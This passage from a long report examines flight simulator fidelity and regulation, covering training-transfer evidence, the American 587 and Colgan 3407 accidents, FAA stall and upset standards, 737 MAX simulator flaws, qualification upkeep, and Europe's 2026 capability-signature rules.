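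The kind of motion used in training affected where the pilots touched down, how many further stall warnings they triggered while recovering from a stall, and how useful they thought the motion was. These results show that training motion can change later performance, which the Volpe experiments had given little reason to expect. However, some of the effects were only marginally significant, and the researchers had chosen tasks that were likely to reveal an effect of motion. The participants were also light-aircraft pilots flying an airliner, so the findings may not apply to airline crews.

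The quality of the motion complicates all these comparisons. A platform can move at the wrong time or by the wrong amount, so an experiment that finds no benefit from it does not rule out a benefit from better motion. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung suggested in *Objective Motion Cueing Criteria for Commercial Transport Simulators* (2018) that some existing types of platform could probably be tuned to give more faithful cues. The FAA sets no pass mark for the overall quality of motion, so two Level D simulators may both meet the motion requirement yet feel quite different to pilots.

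O'Malley et al. (2016) note in their review of earlier work that pilots consistently prefer simulators with motion. This preference is a reason to take motion seriously, since pilots who believe in a simulator may work harder in it, but it isn't evidence that they learn more.

### Comparing one level with another

Most transfer experiments compare training with a device to training without one, or a device with a single feature to one without it. An authority that gives more credit for one qualification level than for another needs a comparison between those levels. Researchers would have to randomly assign pilots to train at each level, with the same syllabus, instructors and number of hours. Check pilots who did not know which group each pilot had trained in would then test everyone in the aircraft.

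A Level D simulator would be convenient for this because engineers could narrow its view, slow its response and restrict its motion to imitate Levels A, B and C while keeping the same cockpit. Any difference in the pilots' later flying would then come from the features that define the levels rather than the age or make of the machine. The researchers would also need to test the pilots again some months later, because pilots trained at different levels may perform equally well at first but lose their skills at different rates.

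If an experiment found no difference between two simulator levels, that alone would not justify giving them equal credit. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as 50 metres in the average touchdown point, and then recruit enough pilots to rule out a larger difference.

No published study seems to have done this for Levels A to D. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* probably comes closest. In it, Volpe researchers compared low-hour pilots trained in a full flight simulator with others trained in a high-level FTD that had a moving seat. The comparison is useful to an airline choosing between the two machines, but no FAA level requires a moving seat, and the seat may supply some of the motion cues that a motion platform would have provided. In a 1985 Ohio State University study cited by AVweb, people who felt motion only as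 pressure from the seat performed indistinguishably from people whose whole bodies moved.

European airlines may already hold some useful data. The more experienced pilots on zero flight time courses can train in either Level C or Level D simulators. Airlines routinely record flight data, so a researcher could compare the two groups' touchdown points and descent rates on their first landings in the aircraft, and count how often supervisors took control. The researcher would have to leave out less experienced pilots, who can use only Level D. Airlines that buy Level D simulators may also differ in their instructors and recruitment, so the results would be weaker than those of a randomised experiment, but they would come from real aircraft and the pilots whom the rule affects.

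Neither method would show whether the credit is earned for emergencies. Researchers cannot ethically fail engines on airliners at the critical moment to compare pilots trained at different simulator levels, and real failures are too rare to provide a quick answer.

### Why regulators still require fidelity

Regulators can reasonably require a simulator to match the aircraft closely even when they cannot show that this improves training. A missing cue could leave a crew unprepared for an emergency, which is worse than an airline wasting money on an unnecessary motion platform. Small experiments that find no difference are poor grounds for removing a feature if pilots will have no chance to correct bad habits in the aircraft before they carry passengers.

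A comparison with aircraft data may also be the best evidence available for emergencies that are too dangerous to stage in the aeroplane. Bürki-Cohen, Soja and Longridge add in *Simulator Fidelity Requirements* that simulators have practically eliminated training accidents at major airlines, which is a benefit even if pilots learn no better than before.

Fidelity is also easier to regulate than transfer of training. An engineer can repeat a response-delay test every year and expect almost the same result, but a transfer ratio changes with the students, the instructors and the syllabus, as the two experiments with the Link trainer suggest. A good result for one task also does not carry over to the next, and an authority could hardly run a new experiment for every simulator and course.

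Authorities also use simulators to test pilots, and testing needs fidelity for a different reason than training does. A crude training device can teach a procedure well, but an examiner uses a simulated landing to judge how the pilot would land the aircraft. If the simulator is easier or harder to fly than the aircraft, the examiner may pass the wrong people, however much they have learned.

These arguments are strongest when the simulator replaces the aircraft completely. They are weaker for an instrument student who will spend at least 20 more hours in an aeroplane with an instructor, who will notice poor transfer before the test. Excessive requirements can also reduce safety by making training harder to afford. In 1999 an approved computer-based trainer cost $5,000 to $10,000 and an airline simulator up to $20 million. Some of the experts GAO interviewed thought cheap devices could raise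 the general standard of instrument flying by letting pilots practise who would otherwise have had no trainer.

Precaution may justify requiring some motion or a short response delay, but it can't justify setting the limit at 100 milliseconds instead of 150, or crediting 20 hours instead of 10. Justifying those numbers requires measurements of pilots, which the FAA was not collecting in 1999. GAO searched about 700 studies and articles and found no evidence on whether pilots trained in these devices were safer or less safe in the long run. The FAA had asked users of the new computer trainers to report their experience voluntarily, but two years later it had received no reports.

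GAO recommended that the FAA use the application form for an instrument rating to ask pilots how many hours they had trained in each kind of device. Researchers could then compare the answers with later accident records. FAA officials said they would make the change as soon as possible. The experts GAO consulted thought such records could reveal a large increase in risk within a few years, although the comparison would be statistically difficult.

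## Limiting credit to what the simulator can show

Airlines rely on simulators to train pilots for emergencies, some of which take an aeroplane into conditions that no test crew has recorded. A simulator's validated envelope is the range of conditions in which data support its behaviour. Outside that envelope, the computer still calculates forces from whatever numbers the flight model contains, and the pilot still sees and feels a convincing aeroplane.

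Training in those conditions may be useless, or it can cause negative transfer, in which a pilot performs worse in the aircraft than they would have without the training.

### The upset exercise before American Airlines 587

In 1996 American Airlines began developing a course on recovering from upsets, in which an aeroplane pitches or rolls far beyond its normal attitudes. A review of accidents to large airliners over the previous decade had found that loss of control was the leading cause, and few airline pilots had been trained to deal with it. The FAA had encouraged such training in a 1995 bulletin but left each airline to check whether its simulators could support the manoeuvres.

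The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) accident report on Flight 587, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), describes one of the exercises. The instructor told the pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake, the turbulent air trailing from its wings. The instructor then pressed a button, and the simulator rolled about 10 degrees one way and more than 90 degrees the other.

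To make sure every pilot reached such a steep bank, the airline had programmed the simulator to ignore the rudder and roll controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. The pilots did not know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

The exercise differed from a real wake encounter in an Airbus A300 in several ways:

- Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and none estimated more than 60.
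- In the real aircraft, the controls work throughout. A pilot who pushes a rudder pedal hard at high speed gets a large and sometimes delayed response.
- At 240 knots, the A300-600's rudder pedals should stop after 7.9 degrees of travel. In the simulator, investigators' test pilots pushed them to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees, because the software made the simulated control cables too stretchy.
- The simulator could not reproduce the sideways forces that the pilots would have felt.

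After the accident, six pilots repeated the exercise for the investigators with different combinations of roll control and rudder. On average, the simulator reached between 104 and 107 degrees of bank whether they used full rudder or none. A pilot therefore could not have learned from practicing the exercise that the rudder was unnecessary, let alone dangerous.

Manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for these manoeuvres, so the FAA could not confirm that any simulator reproduced them correctly. American's manager of simulation engineering said the airline had monitored the angle of attack and the sideslip (how much the aeroplane moves sideways through the air) and had stayed within valid data. Both accounts could be true, because an aeroplane can bank 90 degrees while the air still meets its wings at an ordinary angle, and the aerodynamic forces depend much more on that angle than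 on the bank. A better flight model would not have fixed the exercise, because the airline had deliberately overridden the model.

The airline had received warnings. In May 1997, one of its senior managers wrote that its simulator training at high angles of attack was "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. The next month, Airbus's chief test pilot told colleagues that simulators were particularly inaccurate at large sideslip angles. But in August, Airbus, Boeing and the FAA called the course "excellent" in a joint letter, though they objected to its emphasis on the rudder.

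### What the NTSB concluded about the pilot's rudder use

On 12 November 2001, Flight 587 flew into another airliner's wake shortly after leaving New York. The encounter was mild, but the first officer pushed the right rudder pedal fully and then alternated between full left and full right. Within seconds the tail fin broke off under a load about twice the highest expected in service. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The NTSB calculated that the aeroplane would have steadied itself if he had stopped moving the pedals at any point before the fin failed.

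The NTSB found that the probable cause was the loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" rudder inputs. It named two contributing factors: the design of the A300-600's rudder system, which was unusually sensitive at high speed, and elements of American's course. It did not find that the simulator exercise had affected the first officer's behavior, but concluded that it "could have caused" him to exaggerate the danger of wakes and to learn control techniques that would produce a surprising response in flight.

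The first officer's history explains some of this caution. In 1997, while flying a Boeing 727, he responded to a wake by rapidly pushing the pedals in alternation, and told his captain that the course required it. He had attended the classroom part of the course by then, but his first simulator session was about two months away, so the simulator cannot have started the habit. Four sessions between 1997 and 2000 may have strengthened it. The captain had never seen another pilot respond to a wake that way, even though American taught the course throughout the airline.

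Two of the five board members wanted the NTSB to list the course ahead of the rudder design. They pointed out that investigators had found no example of the first officer using the rudder unusually before he took the course. That is evidence against the course as a whole, but it does not separate the simulator's effect from the classroom's.

American later stopped presenting the exercise as a wake encounter. Instructors now put the simulator into an upset, freeze it, discuss the situation and then let the pilot recover.

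### Colgan Air 3407 and the law that followed

An aeroplane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose. In February 2009, a Colgan Air Q400, a twin-engine turboprop, slowed too much while approaching Buffalo, New York. The FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400* describes how the captain overrode the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a warning, and the stick pusher, which moves the column forward to lower the nose. The captain pulled back instead, and the aeroplane stalled completely. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

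At the time, airlines trained pilots to recover at the first warning of a stall, so a crew might never practise what came after the warning. NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) reprints a finding from the accident investigation that this training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall and had not covered recovery from a full one.

The captain also had weaknesses that a better simulator might not have fixed. According to the NTSB's full accident report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), he had repeatedly failed flight tests at the first attempt, and a previous airline had twice marked his simulator approaches to the stall as unsatisfactory. Yet the pilot who checked him on the Q400 called his performance in the simulator "well above average". When a check ends at the first stall warning, the examiner learns little about how the pilot will respond to a stick pusher.

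In its *Colgan Recommendations* (2022), reprinted from the accident report, the NTSB asked the FAA to require training in unexpected, fully developed stalls and to set minimum standards of simulator fidelity for that training. The standards were to cover the angles the model must represent, motion cues, comparison with flight-test data from beyond the stall, and a warning when the simulator leaves its envelope.

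Congress acted on the training recommendations in Public Law 111-216, signed in August 2010. The law directed the FAA to make airlines train crews to avoid and recover from stalls and upsets. In November 2013 the FAA published a rule requiring this training, as well as training for bounced landings and for take-offs and landings in gusting crosswinds. Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply. FAA's *Code of Federal Regulations* (2024) sets Level C as the normal minimum for the stall and upset training, but lets the agency approve alternatives for up to 12 months at a time.

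The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA acknowledged many full flight simulators lacked the data needed for full stalls and upset recovery. The law did not allow the agency to exempt airlines from upset training, so it had to define an adequate simulator, which it did in the 2016 amendment to Part 60.

In that rule, the FAA listed Flights 587 and 3407 among four accidents in which poor simulator fidelity, or a simulator's inability to support certain training, may have been a factor. On Colgan Flight 3407, the FAA went slightly further than the NTSB, which criticised what the training covered.

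### The five standards

The table shows what the FAA now requires for each task and what it dropped or relaxed after receiving about 675 comments.

| Task | What the simulator must do | What the FAA dropped or relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Full stall | Represent the aircraft to at least 10° of angle of attack beyond the stall, and satisfy an expert pilot | Compulsory qualification of every new simulator for full stalls |
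| Upset recovery | Keep a minimum set of recoveries within the validated envelope, record them for replay and give the instructor feedback | Audio and video recording |
| Icing | Reproduce the way ice changes the aircraft's aerodynamics | Any need for flight-test data, if engineering analysis can support the model |
| Gusting crosswind | Offer realistic gusts during take-off and landing | Gust models drawn from an older windshear training aid |
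| Bounced landing | Reproduce the effects of touching down at an abnormal angle, including a tail strike | Calculation of excessive loads on the nosewheel |

The older standards for stalls mostly checked the speed at which the simulated aeroplane stalled. A simulator could pass while barely reproducing the shaking, the sluggish controls or the sudden roll that can come with a stall. The older icing test referred to increases in weight, but ice is dangerous mainly because it spoils the shape of the wing. A pilot who had trained with only the extra weight could miss the signs that an aeroplane was about to stall at an unexpectedly high speed.

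The simulator manufacturer CAE objected to the 10-degree requirement for stalls, arguing that the model should not have to extend that far because a pilot who recovers correctly reduces the angle of attack at once. The NTSB supported the requirement and noted that the Colgan aeroplane had reached 13 degrees beyond its stall angle.

The FAA kept the 10-degree limit because a trainee may mistakenly resist the stick pusher for a few seconds, and the model must still behave plausibly while the trainee realises the error. The Colgan aeroplane reached its highest angle of attack only after about 30 seconds of wrong inputs, and an instructor should stop the exercise long before that. In a 2004 Pinnacle Airlines accident, the angle of attack went beyond the proposed range about 11 seconds after the pusher first acted. The limit is therefore enough for a supervised lesson, although a simulator that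 only meets this limit could not reproduce either accident in full.

### Accepting a stall model when flight data are scarce

Manufacturers rarely fly an airliner deep into a stall to record how it behaves, and the data for older types may lack some necessary measurements. The FAA's *FSTD Directive 2* (2016), which applies to existing simulators, sets out what the agency will accept instead.

For simulators it first qualified before 31 May 2016, the FAA requires measured tests of wings-level stalls in the climb after take-off and on approach or landing. An expert pilot can instead judge stalls in a turn or at cruising altitude by flying them in the simulator. If the existing flight data are unsuitable for the measured tests, the FAA may accept other evidence, including the opinion of a pilot with direct experience of how that aircraft stalls. Such a pilot can also approve the way the simulator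 shakes during a stall.

A company that supplies flight models can have the expert pilot assess the stall in its engineering simulator instead of the airline's simulator, and then certify the result. The airline must run further tests to show that its training simulator reproduces the approved model, but the evidence about the real aircraft still comes from the data used to build the model and from the pilot's memory.

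An expert pilot's judgement of a simulated stall is weaker evidence than a flight recording. A test pilot may have stalled the aircraft only gently, in smooth air, with the centre of gravity in a favourable place, and may not notice if the simulated wing drops 30 degrees instead of 20. The FAA will consider a deviation if an operator cannot find a suitable expert, and some old or rare types may have very few.

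The agency's choice is still defensible for training, because a pilot can learn to lower the nose first without knowing exactly how far a wing will drop. An expert's approval is much weaker support for testing precise control after the stall, because the pass mark would depend on details that nobody had measured.

### Directive 2 and the instructor's display

Existing simulators keep their original standard except for the five tasks in Directive 2. After 12 March 2019, an airline could earn credit for any of these tasks only in a simulator that the FAA had evaluated and qualified for that task. The stall section covers only training that continues beyond the first stall warning.

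A simulator's owner could apply for all five tasks, some of them or none. If the simulator passed a task, the FAA added that task to its Statement of Qualification. For upset recovery and icing, the agency could also limit its approval to manoeuvres that had adequate data. A Level D simulator can therefore keep its grade with none of the five tasks on its statement.

The FAA estimated that modifying existing simulators for the new training would cost $72.7 million. It argued that owners would recover the money by renting out their simulators, and that an owner who did not expect to recover it could leave the simulator unmodified.

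For upset training, the instructor must be able to see whether a manoeuvre stayed within the simulator's validated envelope and the aircraft's operating limits, and which controls the trainee used. The usual method is a chart of angle of attack against sideslip, with a moving point for the simulated aeroplane. Engineers mark the regions where flight tests support the model, where it depends on wind-tunnel data or analysis, and where it is only extrapolating. The FAA decided that an airline could give the instructor this information in other ways.

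Instructors need to see the trainee's inputs because a recovery can look successful from the aeroplane's attitude alone. In American Airlines' old exercise, a pilot could return to level flight after pushing a rudder pedal to its limit. An instructor with the new display would have seen the pedal movement and could have explained what it would do to a real A300. This works only if the instructor understands the display, so the FAA's advice on upset training includes extra training for instructors on the limitations of simulation.

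The display can warn only about the quantities engineers chose to monitor, so a fault elsewhere in the simulator can leave the point well inside the validated region.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the trim wheel

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, software that adjusts the aeroplane's tail to push the nose down. Boeing's procedure was for pilots to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail and then adjust the tail by hand, using a wheel beside their seats. At high speed, air pressing on a badly adjusted tail can make that wheel extremely hard to turn.

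The New York Times' *Boeing 737 Max Simulators Are in High Demand. They Are Flawed* (2019) reported that Boeing had recreated the Ethiopian flight in a simulator while testing a fix for MCAS. According to Africanews' *Boeing says it has corrected simulator software of 737 MAX jets* (2019), the newspaper also reported that Boeing had recently found that airlines' simulators could not adequately reproduce conditions that contributed to the crashes. Boeing said on 17 May 2019 that it had corrected the software and improved the simulation of the forces on the wheel.

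The news report *Boeing acknowledges flaw in 737 MAX simulator software* noted that Boeing had not said when it first learned of the problem or whether it had told regulators. In June 2019, IndustryWeek's *Boeing Updates Older 737 Simulators in Wake of Fatal Max Crashes* reported that simulators of the previous generation of 737 also gave pilots inaccurate forces during the same procedure.

Boeing's statements do not show that the fault contributed to either crash. At the time, the FAA did not require pilots of the older 737 to train in a MAX simulator before flying the MAX, so the error in the older simulators may have affected more pilots. A crew that had found the trim wheel easy to turn in training would have had no reason to expect it to be hard to turn in flight, or to slow the aircraft before attempting the procedure.

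Ordinary qualification tests could miss this fault. The FAA's standard measurements cover the forces on the control column, control wheel and rudder pedals, and the position and speed of the tail adjustment, but not the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand. An evaluating pilot could turn the trim wheel, but would notice the error only at high speed with the tail far out of position.

Adding a test would not necessarily have helped, because the manufacturer normally supplies both the model and the reference data. If Boeing's figures for the wheel had been too low in both, the simulator would have passed. A useful test would have needed a measurement from the aircraft, or at least a calculation based on different figures. Boeing did have something outside its model to compare the simulator with, because it was trying to recreate an actual accident.

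### Withholding credit task by task

These cases suggest that before giving credit, an authority should first list the conditions that matter for the task, starting from accident reports and emergency checklists. The tests a simulator has already passed are a poor starting point because they leave out whatever their designers did not think of. For each step in a checklist, engineers can ask which control the pilot will use, how fast the aeroplane may be flying and how hard the pilot may have to push. Those questions would have added use of the trim wheel at high speed to the list.

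The authority then records the evidence for each condition and marks any condition supported by no data or only by another simulation. It also checks what the exercise adds to the model, because a table of aerodynamic data would not show additions such as American's disabled controls. The authority withholds credit only for tasks that depend on a marked condition.

The next table applies this to an invented Level D simulator. The decisions are illustrations and are not FAA rulings.

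| Task | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recover at the first stall warning | Flight-test recordings | Full credit |
| Recover from a full stall with the wings level | Flight-test recordings and an expert pilot | Full credit |
| Recover from a full stall in a turn | An expert pilot's judgement | Credit for training only |
| Recover from a steep bank using the roll controls | Angle of attack and sideslip stay within the data | Credit if the controls work throughout |
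| Recover using large rudder inputs | Sideslip goes beyond the data | No credit; the instructor stops the exercise |
| Adjust the tail by hand at high speed | No measurement of the force on the wheel | No credit until engineers measure it |

Sometimes a small change to the exercise is enough. An instructor can end an upset before the simulator leaves the flight conditions its data supports, or teach the steps of the trim procedure without letting trainees judge from the simulator's wheel how much effort it takes. The simulator keeps its credit for instrument approaches and engine failures, which do not depend on the missing data.

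The procedure depends on the list being complete, but the list may omit an unfamiliar combination of failures. After a new accident, the authority should re-examine tasks it has already credited. Directive 2 works this way for five tasks but does not require operators to look for others.

### Whether imperfect stall training is better than none

An airline could object that waiting for good data leads to deaths. Stalls were a leading cause of fatal loss-of-control accidents when the FAA was preparing its rules, and just over ten years passed between the Colgan accident and the training deadline. A pilot who has felt a stick pusher in a rough simulation is less likely to fight one in the air. The most important lesson, to lower the nose even when the ground is close, applies to every airliner and can be taught without an exact model.

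This objection is sound when the simulator's errors do not affect the lesson, but in American's exercise they did. The airline had also reasoned that some upset training was better than none, and its simulator made large, fast control inputs look harmless. Before giving credit, an authority can check for such errors by having pilots deliberately use the wrong technique. If they can pull back throughout a stall and still recover, or stamp on the rudder pedals without consequence, they may learn to do the same in the aircraft. The simulator is equally unsuitable if the correct technique fails.

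Regulators can also withhold credit without ruling out training. After Flight 587, the NTSB concluded that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because they were less likely to convey false information. A trainee can learn from a diagram what happens in a stall without forming a false idea of how it feels. The trainee would still need physical practice with the stick pusher, so the full-stall standard is still worth meeting.

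## Keeping, restricting and withdrawing a qualification

A simulator keeps its qualification level only while its operator and the authority keep checking it. The level records what the authority found when it examined that particular device, in its condition at the time. Afterwards, motors wear out, projectors dim, engineers change the software, and the aircraft it simulates may change.

### The routine checks

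In the United States, the simulator's sponsor must complete a functional preflight check within the 24 hours before any session that earns credit. The sponsor must also spread the measured tests in the qualification test guide (QTG) over at least four evenly spaced inspections a year. The FAA recommends a mix of performance, handling, motion, visual and sound tests at each inspection, so a fault in any of these areas has a good chance of being found within months.

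The FAA normally evaluates a new simulator again within six months and then every 12 months. It visits more often if it learns of problems, and it can extend the interval to as much as 36 months if the sponsor's quality system justifies it. A visit up to three calendar months early or late counts as on time, but after that nobody may use the simulator for credit until it passes. Each visit takes about four hours. The inspectors review the sponsor's results, repeat roughly 8 to 15 of the measured tests, and spend about two-thirds of the time flying a sample of tasks.

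The FAA can also visit unannounced, because a sponsor that knows the date can have the simulator in its best condition. If a crew is training, an inspector can watch the session.

Between visits, the main safeguard is the discrepancy log. Any instructor, examiner or preflight inspector who finds a fault must enter it at the end of the session, and the sponsor must later add what it did, who did it and when. The FAA can withdraw a simulator's qualification over an incorrect entry that the agency could have relied on, even if the mistake was honest. The log depends on people noticing faults, and an instructor who uses the same simulator every day may get used to a slow deterioration.

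### A failed motion actuator

Suppose one of the six actuators (powered legs) that move a Level D simulator's platform fails on Thursday 5 March. The safety system parks the platform, but everything else works.

Part 60 allows a simulator with a broken component to stay in use, but forbids anyone from knowingly using it for a task that needs that component to work. The FAA leaves instructors and examiners to judge which tasks those are. The next table gives illustrative decisions, based partly on what the FAA allows in a Level 7 flight training device, which has no motion.

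| Task | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists, engine start, programming the navigation computer | Continue | Motion plays no part |
| First lessons in landing | Continue if the instructor agrees | The FAA allows introductory landing training at Level 7 |
| Landings in a proficiency check | Stop | The FAA does not accept Level 7 for this |
| Engine failure during take-off | Stop | The pilot may feel the swerve before seeing it |
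| Full stall | Stop | The pilot needs to feel the aeroplane shake and roll |

Another instructor might reasonably stop the landing lessons too, so what a trainee can do that day depends partly on who is teaching.

When a simulator has a fault, the instructor enters it in the log. The sponsor must keep a list of broken parts in or beside the simulator and give users, including any other airline that rents it, an accurate description of its condition. The rule on defects does not require the sponsor to report each fault to the FAA.

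The sponsor has 30 calendar days to repair the actuator. Counting from the day of the failure, the deadline falls on Saturday 4 April, so the FAA extends it to Monday 6 April. If the replacement will arrive after that, the sponsor needs the FAA's permission to keep using the simulator without it. Requesting a permanent downgrade, which doesn't require a new initial evaluation, would not help here because even Level A requires a moving platform.

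The simulator remains at Level D throughout because the FAA treats the restriction as temporary. An airline that checked only the level would not know that the platform was parked.

If the FAA concludes that a simulator no longer meets its standard, it can withdraw all or part of the qualification. It must normally give the sponsor at least seven days to respond, and its decision takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the sponsor receives it. An appeal suspends the decision. In an emergency, the FAA can withdraw the qualification on the day the sponsor receives the notice. The normal procedure protects sponsors from hasty decisions, but it also lets some training continue in a simulator that the FAA already considers substandard. The rule on defects still bars any task that needs a faulty part.

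### When the aircraft's software changes

A manufacturer might change an aircraft's flight-control software so that the nose rises more gently at low speed, and publish new flight-test data. The sponsor must tell the FAA about the data within 10 days of learning of them. Within 45 days, it must say when it will update the simulator or explain why it won't. It might have a good reason not to, for example if its customers all fly aircraft with the old software. The FAA can overrule the sponsor with a directive if flight safety requires the update, whatever standard the simulator originally met.

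Updating the software counts as a modification because it changes how the simulator handles. The sponsor must describe the change to both the FAA's simulator office and the official who approves the training programme. It must also rerun the affected tests, have a pilot confirm that the simulator still represents the aircraft, and update the master test guide.

The sponsor can use the modified simulator as soon as both offices approve. It can also do so after 21 days if neither has replied, or if one has approved and the other has not replied. The FAA decides whether the change requires a new evaluation of all or part of the simulator. The 21-day rule prevents a slow office from keeping an expensive simulator idle, but it treats a missing reply as approval. The FAA reduces that risk by requiring new test results that it finds acceptable before training resumes.

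Operators in Europe will have more responsibility from 30 April 2028, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) starts to apply. They will need a system for finding and incorporating aircraft changes that are essential for training, even if no safety order requires those changes. They will normally need the authority's approval before making a major modification, such as one that affects the qualification certificate. An operator that has managed changes properly for 36 months can ask the authority to approve its own procedure. Once the procedure is approved, the operator can make major modifications without waiting for approval each time, but must notify the authority.

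### New aircraft with preliminary data

The FAA can give a simulator an interim qualification based on preliminary data. It then treats the simulator as fully qualified unless it rescinds that status. The sponsor must apply for normal qualification within 12 months of the release of the final data or within two years of the start of the interim qualification, whichever comes first. The FAA can change these deadlines in special circumstances.

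The new European rules allow up to three years. The certificate will mark each affected feature "interim", so a training organisation can see, for example, that the handling is provisional but the visual system is not.

### Automatic loss and storage

A US simulator loses its qualification automatically, without any finding that it is faulty, in four situations:

- The sponsor has neither met the rules on minimum use nor obtained the pilot's annual statement that can replace use.
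- Nobody has carried out the required inspections.
- Someone has moved the simulator and installed it elsewhere, however short the distance.
- The master test guide has gone missing and the sponsor has not replaced it within 30 days.

The FAA then decides whether the simulator needs a full evaluation, a partial one or none. It considers how many inspections the sponsor missed and how well the sponsor looked after the simulator. If the simulator had been in storage for a year, for example, the sponsor would have to repeat the entire QTG.

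The time a simulator spends in storage can also change the standard it has to meet. If the sponsor restores the qualification within two years, the simulator keeps its original standard. After two years or more, it must meet the current one. An old simulator stored for 25 months may therefore need an expensive rebuild that it would not have needed after 23 months.

Europe's new regulation sets no such two-year limit, but the operator and the authority must agree on a plan for storing the device and returning it to service at its original qualification. Europe is also more flexible about moving devices. In its responses to comments on the new guidance, EASA (2026) kept the existing practice of repeating at least a third of the tests after a move, but let the operator and the authority agree on a different amount because devices are becoming more portable.

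### How two simulators at the same level can differ

An older simulator normally keeps its original standard even if it changes owners, so two devices at the same level can differ. The next table compares two invented Level D simulators.

| | First qualified in 2010 | First qualified in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted delay for motion | 150 ms | 100 ms |
| Permitted delay for the outside view | 150 ms | 120 ms |
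| Effect of ice on the wing's lift | Airline credit only after a separate FAA evaluation | Part of the Level D standard |
| Gusting crosswinds and bounced landings | Airline credit only after a separate FAA evaluation | Part of the Level D standard |

An older simulator may still be better than a newer one on a given day, because it may respond faster than its standard requires and the newer one may have a broken actuator.

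A simulator can qualify under an older standard than the one in force at the time. When the FAA changes a standard, a sponsor that has already ordered a simulator can ask for it to be evaluated under the old standard, if the evaluation takes place within 24 months of the change. The FAA published its current standard in March 2016, so a simulator that first qualified in early 2018 might have met the older one.

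Owners don't have to rebuild their simulators after every revision if the simulators can stay qualified under the old standards. This exemption is reasonable for the limits on delay, whose training benefit is uncertain, but it would be much harder to justify for icing.

### What Europe's 2026 rules add

European operators will have to write an equipment specification list for each device, describing its equipment, its capabilities and the standard it met, and display the list with the certificate. For existing devices, the list is due by 30 April 2029, or earlier if the operator applies for a new certificate or wants to use the device in a new or amended training programme. Basic instrument training devices are exempt.

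EASA explained in its formal Opinion proposing the rules, *Update of the flight simulation training device requirements* (2025), that two devices can have the same grades for all fourteen features in the new system and still differ in capability. Systems within a single device can also differ in quality. If the fuel system is more faithful than the hydraulics, the certificate will give the higher grade with an asterisk, and the user will have to consult the list for details.

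Operators must also report figures on each device's performance and use to the authority every year. EASA wants authorities to use these figures to decide which devices need the most attention. An operator might hesitate to report figures that could lead to more inspections, so authorities will need to compare them with the fault records.

The new rules also extend to 24 months the time operators have to complete the functions and subjective tests, which pilots fly. Operators must still complete all the measured tests every 12 months. They had told EASA that four test flights a year added little, but a count of the faults found on those flights would have been better evidence. Some faults that only a pilot would notice may now last longer, although preflight checks and instructors' reports will still reveal many of them.

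EASA's Opinion was a proposal, and only the Commission's regulation is binding. EASA's guidance adds details. *EASA Overhauls Flight Training Simulation Rules* (Lynch, 2026) reported the release of the new framework in July 2026. The table shows where the main details come from.

| Subject | Adopted regulation | Opinion or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate equipment list | The authority records a fault for the operator to correct | The Opinion's summary said the authority could suspend the certificate if the error harmed training |
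| Yearly figures | The operator must supply them | The guidance sets a minimum list of figures |
| Pilot-flown tests | All of them within 24 months | The guidance divides them into at least four roughly equal parts |
| Faults the authority finds | Normally up to 30 days to correct, with extensions if the authority accepts a plan | The guidance separates faults that may harm training from the rest |

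An authority must limit, suspend or revoke a device's certificate if the operator fails to correct an inaccurate equipment list as agreed, if the operator obtained the certificate with falsified documents, or if the device falls short of its standard in a way that harms training. The regulation does not make an inaccurate list a separate ground for suspension, and neither did the EASA draft article that accompanied the Opinion.

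The regulation also leaves room for disagreement about whether a certificate stays valid when the authority misses a yearly evaluation. EASA heard that some authorities considered it invalid, while others thought the authority had broken the rule but the certificate remained valid. EASA declined to add guidance, saying the regulation was already clear. The wording supports the second view, because the certificate depends on the device and its operator meeting their requirements, whereas the authority is responsible for carrying out the evaluation. A European device could therefore keep its certificate valid after a missed evaluation that would have stopped an American device from earning credit.

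## Replacing levels with a list of graded features

From 30 April 2028, the certificate of a newly qualified European simulator will list fourteen features of the simulation, each with one of four grades, instead of naming a type or a level. The European Commission's 2026 regulation calls this list the FSTD capability signature (FCS). EASA's new technical standard, CS-FSTD Issue 1, sets out what a device must do to earn its grades.

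The signature supports a different way of choosing a device, which EASA calls task-to-tool. A training organisation starts with a task, decides how good each feature must be for a pilot to learn that task, and then uses any device that meets those requirements. The method is optional and covers type ratings and airlines' recurrent training.

EASA's *Opinion No 01/2025*, the formal proposal for the rules, describes the old levels as rigid. To earn a level, a device must meet every requirement for it, and it gets no credit for exceeding them. For example, a European FTD 2 with an excellent outside view has the same level as one with no view. In 2020 EASA proposed printing both a level and a signature on each certificate. The proposal drew 1,488 comments, and many people objected that keeping the level would limit what the signature allowed. EASA then dropped levels for new devices.

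### What the new certificate records

Seven of the features describe the simulated aircraft, from its cockpit to its handling on the ground and in the air. Four cover what the pilot hears, feels and sees, and the other three cover navigation, weather and terrain. The grades are:

- **Specific (S)**, the highest. For features that simulate the aircraft, the certificate names the make, model and series, such as a Boeing 737-800.
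- **Representative (R)**. The certificate names only the make and model, such as a Boeing 737.
- **Generic (G)**. The certificate names a group of aircraft, such as medium-weight twinjets.
- **None (N)**. The feature is missing, or it is present but not required. In that case it must not distract the pilot.

The grades apply to the evidence as well as the simulator. Mark Dransfield, a consultant closely involved in EASA's rulemaking, stressed this in a talk that Halldale's *No Level D* reported in November 2026. An operator that wants a specific grade for handling needs data showing how that particular aircraft variant flies, while a generic grade requires only that the simulator handle like a believable member of the aircraft group. The operator must submit a table with its application naming the data source for every measured test, and the authority must assess whether each source is suitable.

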